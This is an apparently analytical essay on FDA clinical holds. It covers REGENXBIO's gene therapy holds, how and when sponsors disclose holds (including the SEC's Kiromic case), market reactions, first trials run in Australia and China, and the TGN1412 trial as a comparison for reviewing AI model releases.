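REGENXBIO had two AAV gene therapies, RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome, both rare inherited diseases that damage the brain in early childhood. On January 28, 2026, it announced that FDA had placed both therapies on hold because one participant who had received RGX-111 had a brain tumour. According to REGENXBIO (2026), a routine scan found the tumour in a five-year-old with no symptoms, four years after treatment. Preliminary genetic tests found that the therapy's DNA had inserted into the tumour's genome and that a nearby growth gene, PLAG1, was overactive. These findings are consistent with insertional mutagenesis, but the company said that nobody had yet established the cause.

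FDA extended the hold to RGX-121 because the products, the patients and the risk were similar. The chief executive, Curran Simpson, said he was surprised, since the two "are separate therapies" and none of the 32 participants treated with RGX-121 had developed a tumour. That record does not rule out a substantial risk. If RGX-121 caused tumours in 9 percent of patients, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among 32, and a higher chance if some patients had not yet had four years for a tumour to appear.

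REGENXBIO's argument is also hard to reconcile with how gene therapy companies usually present their products. In the same announcement, the company said that thousands of patients had received treatments based on its AAV technology. In 2023 Jonathan Jazayeria of Kite complained that FDA treats each next-generation cell therapy as if it were "starting from square one", and said Kite had used data from one CAR-T product to skip much of the dose-finding for another. FDA has a formal designation for technologies that companies reuse in this way, and it revoked Sarepta's when it imposed the July hold. FDA's position seems more consistent, because if good results from one product can shorten the testing of a similar one, a tumour in one is a reason to examine the other closely.

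RGX-121 then went through a confusing few months:

- On February 9 REGENXBIO announced that FDA had refused its marketing application. FDA questioned which patients the trial had enrolled and whether the outside patients used for comparison were similar enough, and it recommended an untreated control group.
- By May FDA had lifted the hold on RGX-121, which REGENXBIO now described as a partial one.
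- On June 22 the company announced that FDA had changed its mind about the application. REGENXBIO would not need more patients, more studies or an untreated group, and planned to refile by the end of September.
- On August 24 it announced a second hold on RGX-121, after spinal scans of five participants showed small nodules or cysts. It no longer expected to refile soon.

The January hold led indirectly to the August one, because REGENXBIO had added spinal scans to its monitoring after the tumour. The five boys had received the therapy about three to six years earlier and had no symptoms. Radiologists thought the masses were probably benign, and brain scans showed none, but nobody had examined the tissue. REGENXBIO pointed out that doctors do not normally scan the spines of children with these diseases, so it is not known how common such masses are without treatment. A Brazilian geneticist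 quoted by the company thought the masses might come from Hunter syndrome itself.

An untreated control group with spinal scans would have helped answer this question. It would also have left some boys untreated while their brains deteriorated, so FDA was not clearly wrong to drop it in June. Scanning boys who, for other reasons, have never had the therapy might provide much of the same information with less harm to them.

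### New leaders at CBER

CBER changed leaders repeatedly during these cases. The Trump administration forced out Marks in March 2025, and several senior people in the gene therapy office left the same month. By then industry's opinion of that office had improved a lot. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *ARM Issues Statement on Dr. Peter Marks* (2025) praised the office's leaders for hiring scientists and modernising their rules over the previous 18 months.

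Vinay Prasad replaced Marks that May. AgencyIQ's *September cell and gene therapy public meeting will fulfill user fee commitment* (2025) cites a STAT News report that CBER put Verdun and her deputy, Rachael Anatol, on leave in June. Prasad left at the end of July, during the Sarepta dispute, and returned within two weeks. By the end of June 2026, Prasad and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, had resigned. Vijay Kumar was also stepping down as acting head of the gene therapy office, so Karim Mikhail, the acting director of CBER, took on that job too (Gardner, 2026, *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down*).

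The new leaders were more flexible about approvals. FDA reversed itself on RGX-121 just after a similar reversal on uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, and BioSpace's *REGENXBIO to resubmit application for Hunter gene therapy* referred to the agency's "regulatory reversal train". In October 2026 FDA proposed an approval framework for treatments that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*). It had also relaxed its expectation of three production runs to validate a manufacturing process, although a former CBER reviewer quoted in RAPS's *FDA touts new flexible approach* saw no new policy in this.

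These measures mostly concern permission to sell, and holds do not seem to have changed in the same way. FDA ordered the August hold two months after the new leadership had revived the RGX-121 application. The findings behind that hold looked milder than January's brain tumour. Under Prasad, who had a reputation for strictness, the agency had lifted Rocket's hold in under three months. These few publicised cases can't establish whether CBER was holding more or fewer new INDs, but they give little sign that trials became easier or harder to stop when the leadership changed.

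One likely reason is that a clinical division director decides on a hold, and a death or tumour forces that decision no matter who runs the centre. Turnover probably does more damage in ordinary thirty-day reviews, where Jadlowsky had noticed the loss of experienced staff.

### Too cautious, or cautious enough?

Critics can point out that many holds turn out to have been unnecessary. In December 2020 FDA placed a hold on the haemophilia treatment Hemgenix after a patient developed liver cancer. Investigators concluded that the therapy was very unlikely to have caused the cancer. FDA lifted the hold after about four months and approved the product in 2022. *Evolving tools and perspectives for the development of cell and gene therapies*, published in Applied Clinical Trials, cites a review of 255 trials of AAV therapies that found 30 holds, 18 of them related to toxicity, and notes that FDA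 lifts most holds eventually.

Delaying treatment can also do permanent harm. In severe Hunter syndrome, developmental delay is obvious by 18 to 24 months of age. The average announced hold lasts about six months, at least a quarter of that time. A hold on a small trial directly affects only the few children who would have joined it, but if it also delays approval, it affects every child with the disease.

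Defenders of FDA can point to Skysona, where the condition that prompted the 2021 hold proved to be an early sign of a cancer risk. They can also point out that companies with a lot of money at stake often reach the same conclusion as FDA. Intellia stopped dosing before FDA told it to. Wu reported that Novartis halted its own trials of a CAR-T therapy for autoimmune diseases in August 2026, after three patients developed a rare and possibly life-threatening inflammatory reaction.

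Later reports of tumours do not always settle whether a therapy causes them. In November 2026 Novartis confirmed nine reported tumours in patients treated with Zolgensma, its approved AAV therapy for spinal muscular atrophy (BioSpace, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, 2026). About 17 in 100,000 American children under 15 develop cancer each year. At that rate, doctors who followed 5,000 treated children for four years would expect three or four cancers even if the drug had no effect. Nine is more than that, but some may be benign, and doctors may look harder for tumours in these children, though they may also fail to report some cases.

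A hold should be judged by how likely the harm seemed at the time and what patients stood to lose by waiting, not only by whether the harm turned out to be real. Parents of a child with a fatal disease might reasonably accept a one in ten risk of cancer, which is roughly what Skysona's trials showed. But they can't make that choice sensibly if nobody has estimated the risk, and a short hold to investigate a first tumour may be the quickest way to get an estimate. The case for a hold gets weaker the longer the hold lasts, particularly if nobody is collecting information that would resolve the question.

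The 2023 complaint and the recent cases also mostly involve different kinds of holds. Guthrie and Eshoo were concerned with problems that a conversation could settle, such as gaps in a new file, and Marks agreed that some such holds were avoidable. The death in Rocket's trial and the tumour in REGENXBIO's are not evidence against the complaint, but the complaint doesn't show that FDA overreacted to them either, since no conversation in January 2026 could have established whether RGX-111 had caused the tumour.

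## Public disclosure of holds and stock market reactions

When FDA orders a hold, it tells the sponsor but not the public. Participants, hospitals and ethics boards hear about it from the sponsor, and everyone else usually depends on the sponsor to announce it. Listed companies often do, partly because securities law bars them from misleading investors. A private company or a university generally doesn't have to announce a hold publicly.

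### What FDA keeps confidential

Section 312.130 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), bars FDA from disclosing that an IND exists unless its existence is already public. Announcing a hold would reveal the IND, so FDA normally discloses neither.

After an IND is publicly announced, FDA may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data if the public needs it to consider a specific pending issue. The rest of the file stays confidential, with narrow exceptions. For example, someone who has received an experimental biological product can ask FDA for any adverse reaction report about that use, under the rule in FindLaw's *Confidentiality of data and information in an investigational new drug notice*.

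The main reason for this secrecy is that an IND explains how to make and test a drug that the sponsor may not sell for years. In 2001, FDA proposed an exception that would have made public certain data on gene therapies and on transplants of animal tissue into people, but it withdrew the proposal in November 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016).

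In October 2026 FDA encouraged sponsors to announce an IND when they file it. According to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026), the agency noted that companies or third parties already disclose about 96 percent of novel drug and biologic filings, though that figure does not cover holds. If outsiders knew when FDA received an IND, they could ask the company thirty days later whether the trial was free to start.

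The public can also notice a hold through ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's trial registry. For most trials after phase 1, the sponsor must update the entry within thirty days of suspending the trial and briefly explain why. The requirement does not apply to phase 1 trials, so it does not reveal holds on most new INDs.

### When a company has to disclose a hold

American securities law does not require a listed company to announce every important fact as soon as it learns it. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not violate the main antifraud rule. The law forbids false statements about material facts and half-truths, which are statements that mislead by leaving a material fact out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

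In practice, a company with a material hold has to disclose it in these situations:

- It is selling shares to the public, and its prospectus discusses the drug or the planned trial.
- It is filing a quarterly or annual report that would be misleading without the hold.
- It chooses to talk about the trial, for instance by repeating a start date that the hold has made unrealistic.

Stock exchanges have broader rules. Nasdaq, where many biotechnology companies list, expects prompt disclosure of material news, but a breach is mainly a matter between the company and the exchange.

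The Securities and Exchange Commission does not list a clinical hold among the events that companies must report within four business days. A company that is not selling shares or discussing the trial may therefore be able to wait for its next quarterly report. Many announce sooner, as Dyne did four days after its hold letter arrived. A large company may never announce a hold on one small trial, because the hold would have little effect on the company's value.

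The antifraud rules also cover sales of private shares, so a private company cannot legally deceive a venture capital fund about a hold, but it can tell the fund in confidence. A university running its own trial usually has no investors to tell.

### Kiromic's hidden holds

The clearest enforcement case concerns Kiromic BioPharma, a Texas company whose only products were two experimental cancer therapies. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Kiromic BioPharma, Inc* (2024), a settlement in which the company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

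Kiromic filed INDs for both therapies in May 2021 and told investors that it expected to hear from the FDA within thirty days. On June 16 and 17 the FDA telephoned Kiromic's chief medical officer to impose a clinical hold on each application. It confirmed the first hold by email, calling one section of the file "grossly deficient", and promised a full letter by mid-July. The chief medical officer recommended prompt disclosure, and the chief executive, Maurizio Chiriva-Internati, agreed.

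Kiromic did not disclose the holds. It had enough cash for about three and a half months, and its underwriters considered the trial timeline the most important part of a planned share sale. The prospectus warned that FDA might impose a hold, although FDA had already imposed two. On July 2 the company raised $40 million.

The SEC's account suggests confusion as well as concealment. Chiriva-Internati gave the board an imprecise update, and some directors thought FDA was still deciding. He did not pass the email to the chief financial officer, Tony Tontat, who told an investor on a June 29 call that FDA normally takes "30 to 60 days" to reply. Chiriva-Internati was on the call and did not correct him.

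An investor who understood the thirty-day wait might have noticed the mistake. Tontat gave May 24 as the filing date, so the wait should have ended by June 23. By June 29 Kiromic would normally have been either free to start its trials or on hold.

The detailed letters arrived on July 13. Three days later Kiromic announced that FDA had "returned with comments" and that the company still expected to start on time. Kiromic first mentioned the holds publicly on August 13, in a press release about a meeting with FDA. The quarterly report it filed the same day left them out.

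After two anonymous complaints, the board investigated, dismissed Chiriva-Internati and reported the company to the SEC. In December 2024 the SEC ordered Kiromic to commit no further violations but did not fine it, citing its cooperation. The SEC also settled charges against both executives. The provisions it used against the company do not require proof of intent to deceive. The case suggests that a company cannot wait for the FDA's written explanation before treating a hold as material, since the misleading share sale took place after the FDA's telephone calls but before its letters.

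The SEC learned about Kiromic's case from the company itself. It may now learn of such cases from FDA, because the two agencies signed a three-year agreement on sharing nonpublic information on August 31, 2026. Hold letters could surface in an SEC investigation or a review of a company's filings, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC and FDA Unite* (2026). WilmerHale's *SEC and FDA Sign Memorandum of Understanding to Share Non-Public Information* (2026) explained that the SEC still cannot pass on FDA's information without written permission. The agreement should therefore discourage false statements about holds, but it does not inform the public about holds that companies may lawfully choose not to disclose.

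### How much companies leave out

No study seems to have compared hold letters with sponsors' announcements, and outsiders could hardly do so while the letters are confidential. The counts of announced holds given earlier suggest that most holds never become public.

The nearest evidence comes from complete response letters, in which FDA refuses to approve a drug for sale. (They are unrelated to a sponsor's complete response to a hold.) In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14 percent, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column in Life Science Leader by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner.

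That percentage may overstate the problem, because a letter can list many small defects that investors don't need to know about. Hold letters may also be shorter and easier to summarise. But a company announcing a hold has the same motive to choose gentle wording, as Kiromic did.

If FDA gave researchers access, they could study holds in much the same way. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* searched press releases and SEC filings for what companies had disclosed about these letters, which reject a marketing application before full review. It counted even a partial mention of FDA's reasons as disclosure. A hold study would also have to record how many days passed before the company disclosed anything.

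### What happens to share prices

Researchers usually measure the market's reaction with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved on the day of the announcement given the movement of the whole market, and subtract this from the actual change to get the abnormal return. Economists have done this for thousands of announcements of trial results, but there seems to be no sound event study of clinical holds.

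Individual cases show that the falls can be large:

- On January 12, 2015, shares in Arrowhead Research fell 28 percent after it disclosed a partial hold on a hepatitis B drug, according to Citeline's *Arrowhead plummets on FDA partial hold*.
- On July 16, 2021, Kiromic's shares had an abnormal fall of 16.36 percent, worth about $9.7 million, after the press release about FDA's "comments".
- On May 27, 2025, Rocket's shares fell by more than 60 percent after it announced a patient's death and the resulting hold.
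- On October 27, 2025, Intellia's shares fell by about 40 percent after it announced a severe liver injury and paused its own trials.

These cases are weak evidence about a typical hold. Journalists and regulators paid attention to them because the fall was large or someone had broken the law, and all four companies were fairly small and depended heavily on the drug concerned. A similar hold might hardly affect the shares of a company the size of Merck.

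A hold's effect on share prices is also hard to separate from that of the news that came with it. Investors in Rocket learned of the death and the hold together, and the death alone would have hurt the shares. Intellia's shares fell two days before FDA ordered the hold, although investors may have expected one. Kiromic's release did not mention a hold, so the market may have reacted to only part of the bad news.

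A good event study would need the dates of all holds on listed companies, including holds the companies announced late or never announced. It would separate holds over injuries from holds over missing information, because investors learn much less from the second kind about whether the drug is dangerous. It would also check whether shares recover when the FDA lifts the hold. The FDA has the dates and reasons, so it could run the study with the SEC.

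Even without an average, the cases help explain why sponsors fear holds so much. A small company often pays for its trials by selling new shares. If the share price falls by a third, the company has to sell 50% more shares to raise the same money, possibly while the trial is stopped.

### FDA's attempt to publish its refusals

The FDA's publication of complete response letters shows what publishing hold letters might involve. In July 2025 the agency released more than 200 redacted letters from 2020 to 2024. That September it released 89 more, on pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

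In April 2026 FDA paused its publication of complete response letters. The law firm Covington & Burling had filed a citizen petition, a formal request to the agency, for an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that publication "contravenes decades of agency practice" and that sponsors should have a say in the redactions (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). The pause became widely known on July 8, and on July 10 FDA posted 14 new letters (Fierce Biotech, 2026). On October 2 FDA described publishing the letters as a continuing commitment. By November 12 it appeared to have stopped again, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

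Publishing letters on unapproved drugs also raises legal problems. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that it violates FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions (Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reported the talk). FDA seems to have recognized the risk. It planned a rule to give the commissioner more discretion to release the letters, and in April Marty Makary, then commissioner, asked Congress for explicit authority.

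Another difficulty is the work of redacting the letters. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier FDA commissioner, favoured publishing them but decided against it, and later wrote that the obstacle was the agency's resources rather than industry's objections.

### Should FDA publish hold letters?

The best argument for publication is that people could learn from other sponsors' mistakes. A company planning a similar product could see which animal study or batch test FDA had found missing. Researchers could also compare holds with FDA's guidance, as suggested earlier. RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* summarises a similar argument about regulatory knowledge from supporters of publishing those letters.

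Publication would also help patients decide whether to join a trial of a related drug, and it would make misleading announcements pointless. Some companies seem to accept publication. When FDA refused to approve Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin in February 2026, the company published FDA's letter with its announcement. Its chief executive told investors he was "proud to be part of that", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

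The arguments against publication are stronger for holds than for refusals. A company seeking approval has usually finished its main trials, while a company filing an IND may not yet have told competitors which drug it is developing. Redacting a hold letter would not protect a company that needs to keep the letter's existence secret. FDA would also have to change section 312.130 before it could publish hold letters, because the planned rule on complete response letters concerns marketing applications, not INDs.

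Disclosing holds would also be more work than publishing complete response letters. The FDA's first published batch of those letters covered five years and contained a little over 200. Pink Sheet counted more than twice that many holds in 2022 alone.

Publication might also lead sponsors to withdraw more INDs during the thirty days to avoid a public hold, which would make the hold rate even harder to interpret. Sponsors might also be less frank with reviewers, a concern Temkin raised about complete response letters. Reviewers might hesitate to order a hold that would cut a company's market value by a third overnight. Listed companies often announce their holds, so some of this pressure already exists, but publication would extend it to private companies.

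Investors might also misread the letters, because a hold over missing paperwork can sound as alarming as one over an injury. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reported that experts questioned whether informing investors is the FDA's job.

FDA could avoid much of the harm of disclosure by publishing redacted letters a year or two after a hold ends or the sponsor abandons the drug. Other sponsors and researchers would still get most of the value, and reviewers would have time to consult the sponsor about redactions. The delayed letters would not help patients or investors while the hold is in force. There is a good case for telling the public sooner when FDA stops an ongoing trial because participants were hurt, since people may be taking similar drugs in other trials. A short notice giving the drug, the date and the general reason would be enough,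 and would need far less redaction than a full letter.

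## Running first trials abroad

A sponsor can avoid the thirty-day wait and the risk of a hold by running its first trial outside the United States. A company that tests a drug in Melbourne or Shanghai under local law does not need an IND, but it must follow the rules on exporting unapproved drugs if it makes the drug in the United States. It can later submit the results to FDA to support a marketing application or an IND for an American trial.

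### What FDA requires of foreign data

Under section 312.120, FDA accepts a well-designed and well-conducted foreign study that had no IND if the study followed good clinical practice and FDA can inspect the site to check the data when it thinks this necessary. Good clinical practice is an international standard for running trials and recording their results. It requires an independent ethics committee to approve the trial before it starts and to keep reviewing it. It also requires documented consent from participants, with an exception for some life-threatening emergencies.

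The sponsor has to show FDA how it met the standard. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the investigators' qualifications, a description of the facilities and the drug, a detailed summary of the protocol and results, the ethics committee's decision, and an account of how investigators obtained consent and what incentives they offered participants. FDA can ask for individual case records and can waive requirements in the interest of public health.

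Before 2008, FDA judged these foreign studies mainly by an ethical code. The studies had to follow the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected participants more, according to the Federal Register (2008). FDA then switched to good clinical practice, which also sets standards for data reliability.

If a study fails the conditions, FDA will not accept it as support but will still examine the data. This seems right because it stops a sponsor from relying on good results from a badly run trial, while letting FDA take account of a death in it.

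Foreign results do not exempt a sponsor from the thirty-day wait before its first American trial, but they may make a hold less likely. If Australian volunteers had already tolerated 49 mg of the invented drug from the earlier sections, reviewers would not have to judge that dose from rat data alone.

### Australia's notification scheme

Nearly all Australian trials of unapproved drugs use the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, in which the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), normally reviews nothing in advance. TGA's *Australian clinical trial handbook* (2006), last updated in 2024, describes the steps:

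1. The sponsor sends the protocol and supporting data to a human research ethics committee. The sponsor must be an Australian entity, so an American company needs a local subsidiary or partner.
2. The committee assesses the scientific design, the balance of risk and benefit, and the ethics. If it lacks the expertise, it can consult outsiders or recommend that the sponsor seek TGA's approval instead.
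3. The hospital or clinic authorises the trial at its site.
4. The sponsor submits an online form to TGA and pays a fee. The notification takes effect at once.

TGA can still ask for the protocol and investigator's brochure, particularly for a first-in-human trial, and question the sponsor about them.

The alternative is the Clinical Trial Approval scheme, under which TGA reviews the safety data before the trial. TGA generally recommends it for high-risk or novel treatments, such as gene therapies, when little is known about their safety. It is compulsory only for the highest-risk class of products made from cells or tissues. Even for those products, a sponsor may be able to use notification if a comparable foreign regulator has approved an equivalent trial. TGA approved only two trials under this scheme in the latest year, according to *Clinical Trials and Good Clinical Practice* by TGA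 officials Policinska and Cecchele (2026). TGA is now revising the scheme to give clearer timeframes and data requirements.

It is hard to say whether the committees protect volunteers as well as FDA's reviewers would. Experts at a January 2026 meeting praised Australia's "remarkable safety record", but the meeting summary, Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Phase 1 Trials* (2026), gives no figures. TGA inspected 21 trial sites in 2025 and found no critical deficiencies. It rated each site in five areas, and 17 of the 105 ratings were for major deficiencies. But TGA's inspectors do not examine ethics committees, so these results provide little evidence of how well the committees review trials.

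### Implied approval in China

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), does review trials in advance. Since 2018 it has let an application take effect if it does not object in time. The limit is 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, and reviews average about 50 working days, according to *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025), published by CCFDIE, an exchange centre attached to the regulator.

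In July 2024 NMPA began a pilot that limited review to 30 working days, and in 2025 it made this a regular route alongside the slower one. The faster route is partly industrial policy. It is open to innovative drugs with national policy support, certain drugs for children and rare diseases, some traditional Chinese medicines, and drugs in global development. If a drug in global development is in phase 3, a Chinese investigator must lead or co-lead the trial.

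Sponsors on the faster route have extra duties. The lead investigator must review the protocol before filing, and the sponsor must prepare a risk management plan and commit to having the first Chinese participant sign a consent form within twelve weeks. In the American government's account, the twelve weeks run from filing, but CCFDIE describes the aim as a prompt start after approval, so they seem more likely to run from approval.

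| Route | Who reviews the evidence first | Regulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, IND | FDA and an IRB | 30 calendar days |
| Australia, notification | An ethics committee | None, as the notice takes effect at once |
| China, ordinary | NMPA and an ethics committee | 60 working days (about 84 calendar days) |
| China, faster | NMPA and an ethics committee | 30 working days (about 42 calendar days) |

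The pilot excluded cell and gene therapies, as the American law firm Covington noted. China has another route for these products, the investigator-initiated trial, which a researcher with interest and funding can start much more easily. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), concedes that this route involves some loss of oversight and quality control.

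Chinese regulators also seem to have intervened less once trials were under way. Su, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China*, found that 298 of the 9,542 trials registered from 2013 to 2019 were suspended, all by their sponsors. China had no rules at that point for lifting a suspension. These figures are only a partial guide to how strict the regulator was, because they exclude applications it rejected before a trial began and because several of the researchers worked for it.

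### How much research has moved

China passed the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021, according to HHS. Later figures suggest a growing lead, though they count different things. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in April 2026 that China had been starting four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States since at least 2024. HHS counts over 7,100 trials of all phases registered in China in 2024, or 39 percent of the world total. The state newspaper China Daily reports more than 2,500 trials of innovative drugs in 2025, or 48 percent.

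None of this shows how many trials left the United States. Chinese companies have been developing more drugs of their own, and they would probably test most of them in China whatever FDA did, so the American share would have fallen even if no American company had moved a trial. According to FDA, eleven of the largest drug companies spent over $150 billion from 2020 to 2025 on early-stage drugs already developed in China, but those purchases don't show that the companies moved their own trials there. A count of American companies' first-in-human trials by country and year would be much better evidence.

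Foreign testing was also common by 2010, when HHS reported that more than half of trial sites were outside the United States and that 80 percent of marketing applications contained foreign data.

Some American companies run their first trials abroad, and the experts at the Duke meeting gave several reasons. Trials there start sooner and cost less, and a young company needs human data to raise money. Australia also offers a substantial tax incentive and simpler contracts. Phase 1 trials in China cost 32 to 52 percent less than American ones, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and a shorter American review would not make American trials cost less.

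### How much of the gap the thirty days explain

The most quoted comparison comes from the FDA, which says that phase 1 trials finish in nine months in China but may take up to two years in the United States. This compares what looks like a typical time in China with an upper limit in the United States. Clinical Trials Arena gives averages for both countries, which is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large, at seven months in China and 17 or more in the United States.

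Both comparisons measure how long it takes to complete a trial. The thirty-day wait ends before anyone takes the drug, so it explains none of the gap if timing starts with the first participant, and at most one month of it if timing starts at filing. Recruitment probably matters more. HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70 percent were willing to.

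Makary said that the average time from a sponsor's request for a pre-IND meeting to clearance of the trial was about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. FDA's review takes up to 30 days of the American total. If the Chinese applications took the average 50 working days to review, that was about 70 calendar days. Preparation therefore took about 350 days in the United States and 150 in China. On these figures, American sponsors spend about 200 days longer on preparation and 40 days less in review, so they take 160 days longer overall.

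The calculation is rough because the two averages cover different drugs and HHS gives the same 380 days as the time to filing the IND, not to clearance. But under either definition, most of the delay comes before the thirty-day clock starts.

HHS estimates that, after clearance, ethics review and contract negotiations can delay the first patient's enrolment by up to 13 months. The National Cancer Institute recommends 90 days for a hospital to open a study, but some data show hospitals taking well over 160 days.

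FDA's thirty-day wait alone would put an American sponsor only slightly behind an Australian one. HHS reports that Australian trials can start less than 70 days after the final protocol, with approval in as little as 21 to 28 days. Those days presumably go to the ethics committee's review, since notifying TGA takes no time and TGA reviews nothing. An American sponsor whose IRB finished its work during FDA's thirty days would therefore lose only two to nine days. Many sponsors lose more because, as HHS points out, some IRBs wait for the IND to take effect before they look at the protocol.

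The Australian sponsor mainly avoids FDA's judgement of how much evidence is enough. The Duke attendees thought that heavy manufacturing requirements before the IND, together with early FDA feedback that went beyond whether the trial was safe to start, could delay a trial, sometimes by years, compared with other countries. If Congress halved the thirty-day wait but reviewers still expected the same data, a sponsor would save fifteen days, whereas keeping the wait and accepting less data could save months.

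### Delays that sponsors cause themselves

Some of the lost time has little to do with FDA. HHS cites a study that found 45 percent of protocol amendments somewhat or completely avoidable, and calls the resulting burden on sponsors "self-inflicted". Another study it cites estimated that simpler protocols and fewer amendments could help cut the cost of bringing a drug to market by up to 22 percent. Agreeing on a budget with a hospital can take from a couple of weeks to several months.

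Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, quotes Francisco Beca of the trial-simulation company QuantHealth, who said that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success" and that sponsors often fall short on trial design. QuantHealth sells help with trial design, but Beca's point is sound, because a faster review of a badly designed trial only gets the sponsor to a useless result sooner.

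Sponsors who run unnecessary studies for fear of a hold are only partly at fault, since HHS concedes that FDA has not clearly communicated what a first trial requires.

### The American response in 2026

Operation TrialBlazer mostly addresses the time before and after FDA's review. Besides the Expedited IND Pilot and the clearer manufacturing requirements described earlier, FDA is considering a rule that would have one IRB review a trial for all its sites, instead of having each site review the same document. It also plans an online tracker so that sponsors can see when FDA has reviewed an amendment and found no need to act. Sponsors can already proceed without this confirmation, but many are apparently reluctant to.

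FDA has also asked Congress for the faster route to first trials mentioned earlier, an optional alternative to the ordinary IND that would rely less on new animal tests. The budget request calls this a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway", according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress. Australia uses that name for a scheme that leaves the review to an ethics committee, but the change FDA describes is mainly to the evidence required. BioCentury (2026) doubted that the pathway would address sponsors' reasons for going abroad.

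Some members of Congress want to copy Australia more closely. Cooley lists three proposals from 2026:

- In February Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, suggested a pilot of faster clearance for low-risk phase 1 studies.
- In May Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, released a draft bill under which FDA would test oversight by outside organisations.
- The House Appropriations Committee encouraged FDA to pilot an Australian-style notification system.

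As of July, none of these had the force of law. A pilot limited to low-risk trials seems the most defensible, because even Australia steers novel, high-risk products towards prior review, although few sponsors go through that review.

### FDA's leverage over foreign trials

The FDA cannot put a hold on a trial in Shanghai that has no IND. It keeps some influence because most sponsors eventually want to sell their drugs in the United States. A sponsor that hopes to use its foreign results in a US application has to plan for section 312.120 from the start, by keeping consent records and choosing sites that will admit American inspectors. If it runs every trial abroad, it must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice before the FDA will approve the drug.

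This leverage is weaker than a hold in two ways. First, it does not reach a company with no plans to sell in the United States. A government trying to influence AI developers that release abroad would have the same difficulty. Second, by the time FDA can refuse to rely on a reckless trial, the volunteers have already taken the drug. FDA says that its ability to oversee safety diminishes when trials move overseas.

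Several proposals would use access to the American market more aggressively to influence where companies run trials. In April 2026 House members, citing concerns about patient safety, human rights and government influence, proposed language in FDA's spending bill that would stop the agency from accepting or considering certain Chinese clinical data in support of an IND, according to Arnold & Porter. FDA and industry have also discussed higher fees for marketing applications without American trial data, and FDA under Makary favoured a fee incentive for companies that run phase 1 trials in the United States, as RAPS reported.

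The concerns about consent are serious. The Duke attendees worried that patients' autonomy was unclear in some countries and that standards for voluntary consent varied. But FDA can already reject a study without valid consent, so a ban would matter mostly for studies that meet the standard or that FDA cannot check. It could also harm American volunteers, because a sponsor that could not use a sound Chinese phase 1 trial might have to repeat it, needlessly exposing more healthy people to the drug. And if the ban on "considering" Chinese trials covered bad results as well as good ones, reviewers might have to ignore an injury in China when judging whether the same dose was safe in the United States.

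A higher fee would avoid that problem, since FDA would still see the data, but it would burden small companies most, and some of them went abroad because they were short of money. The Duke Clinical Research Institute summary suggests a more targeted approach, in which FDA would inspect or certify sites in countries of concern and demand patient-level data and rigorous consent records. This would take more FDA staff time than a ban, but it would address the actual complaint, that nobody can be sure how investigators ran some of these trials.

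## Why a small trial differs from a mass AI release

The thirty-day wait suits a first trial because only a few dozen people take the drug, all with their consent and under close watch, and the investigators can stop dosing at any time. A general release of an AI model has hardly any of these features, which is the strongest objection to basing AI release review on the thirty-day wait.

### How the TGN1412 trial contained its harm

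The 2006 London trial of the antibody TGN1412 shows that a first human trial can go very badly and still reach few people. British and German regulators, not the FDA, had approved it, and the dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated, according to Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010).

Six of the eight healthy men in the trial received the antibody TGN1412, and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the six, gives an hour-by-hour account. Investigators started the infusions ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six men were having a severe inflammatory reaction. After 12 hours one needed a ventilator, and the doctors then moved the other five to intensive care too, fearing the same rapid decline. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys.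 They all survived, though some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design.

The investigators suspended the trial, so nobody else took the drug. They knew who had received it, when, and at what dose. The trial unit was on the grounds of a hospital with intensive care beds, and the sponsor and the company running the trial gave the hospital's doctors their data to help them treat the men.

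The trial injured more people than it had to. The eight infusions started ten minutes apart, so the last began 70 minutes after the first, and the earliest severe headaches began 50 minutes after an infusion. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already ill when the last received the drug, which is possible given this timing. If the investigators had waited two hours after giving the drug to one man, they would probably have injured one volunteer instead of six.

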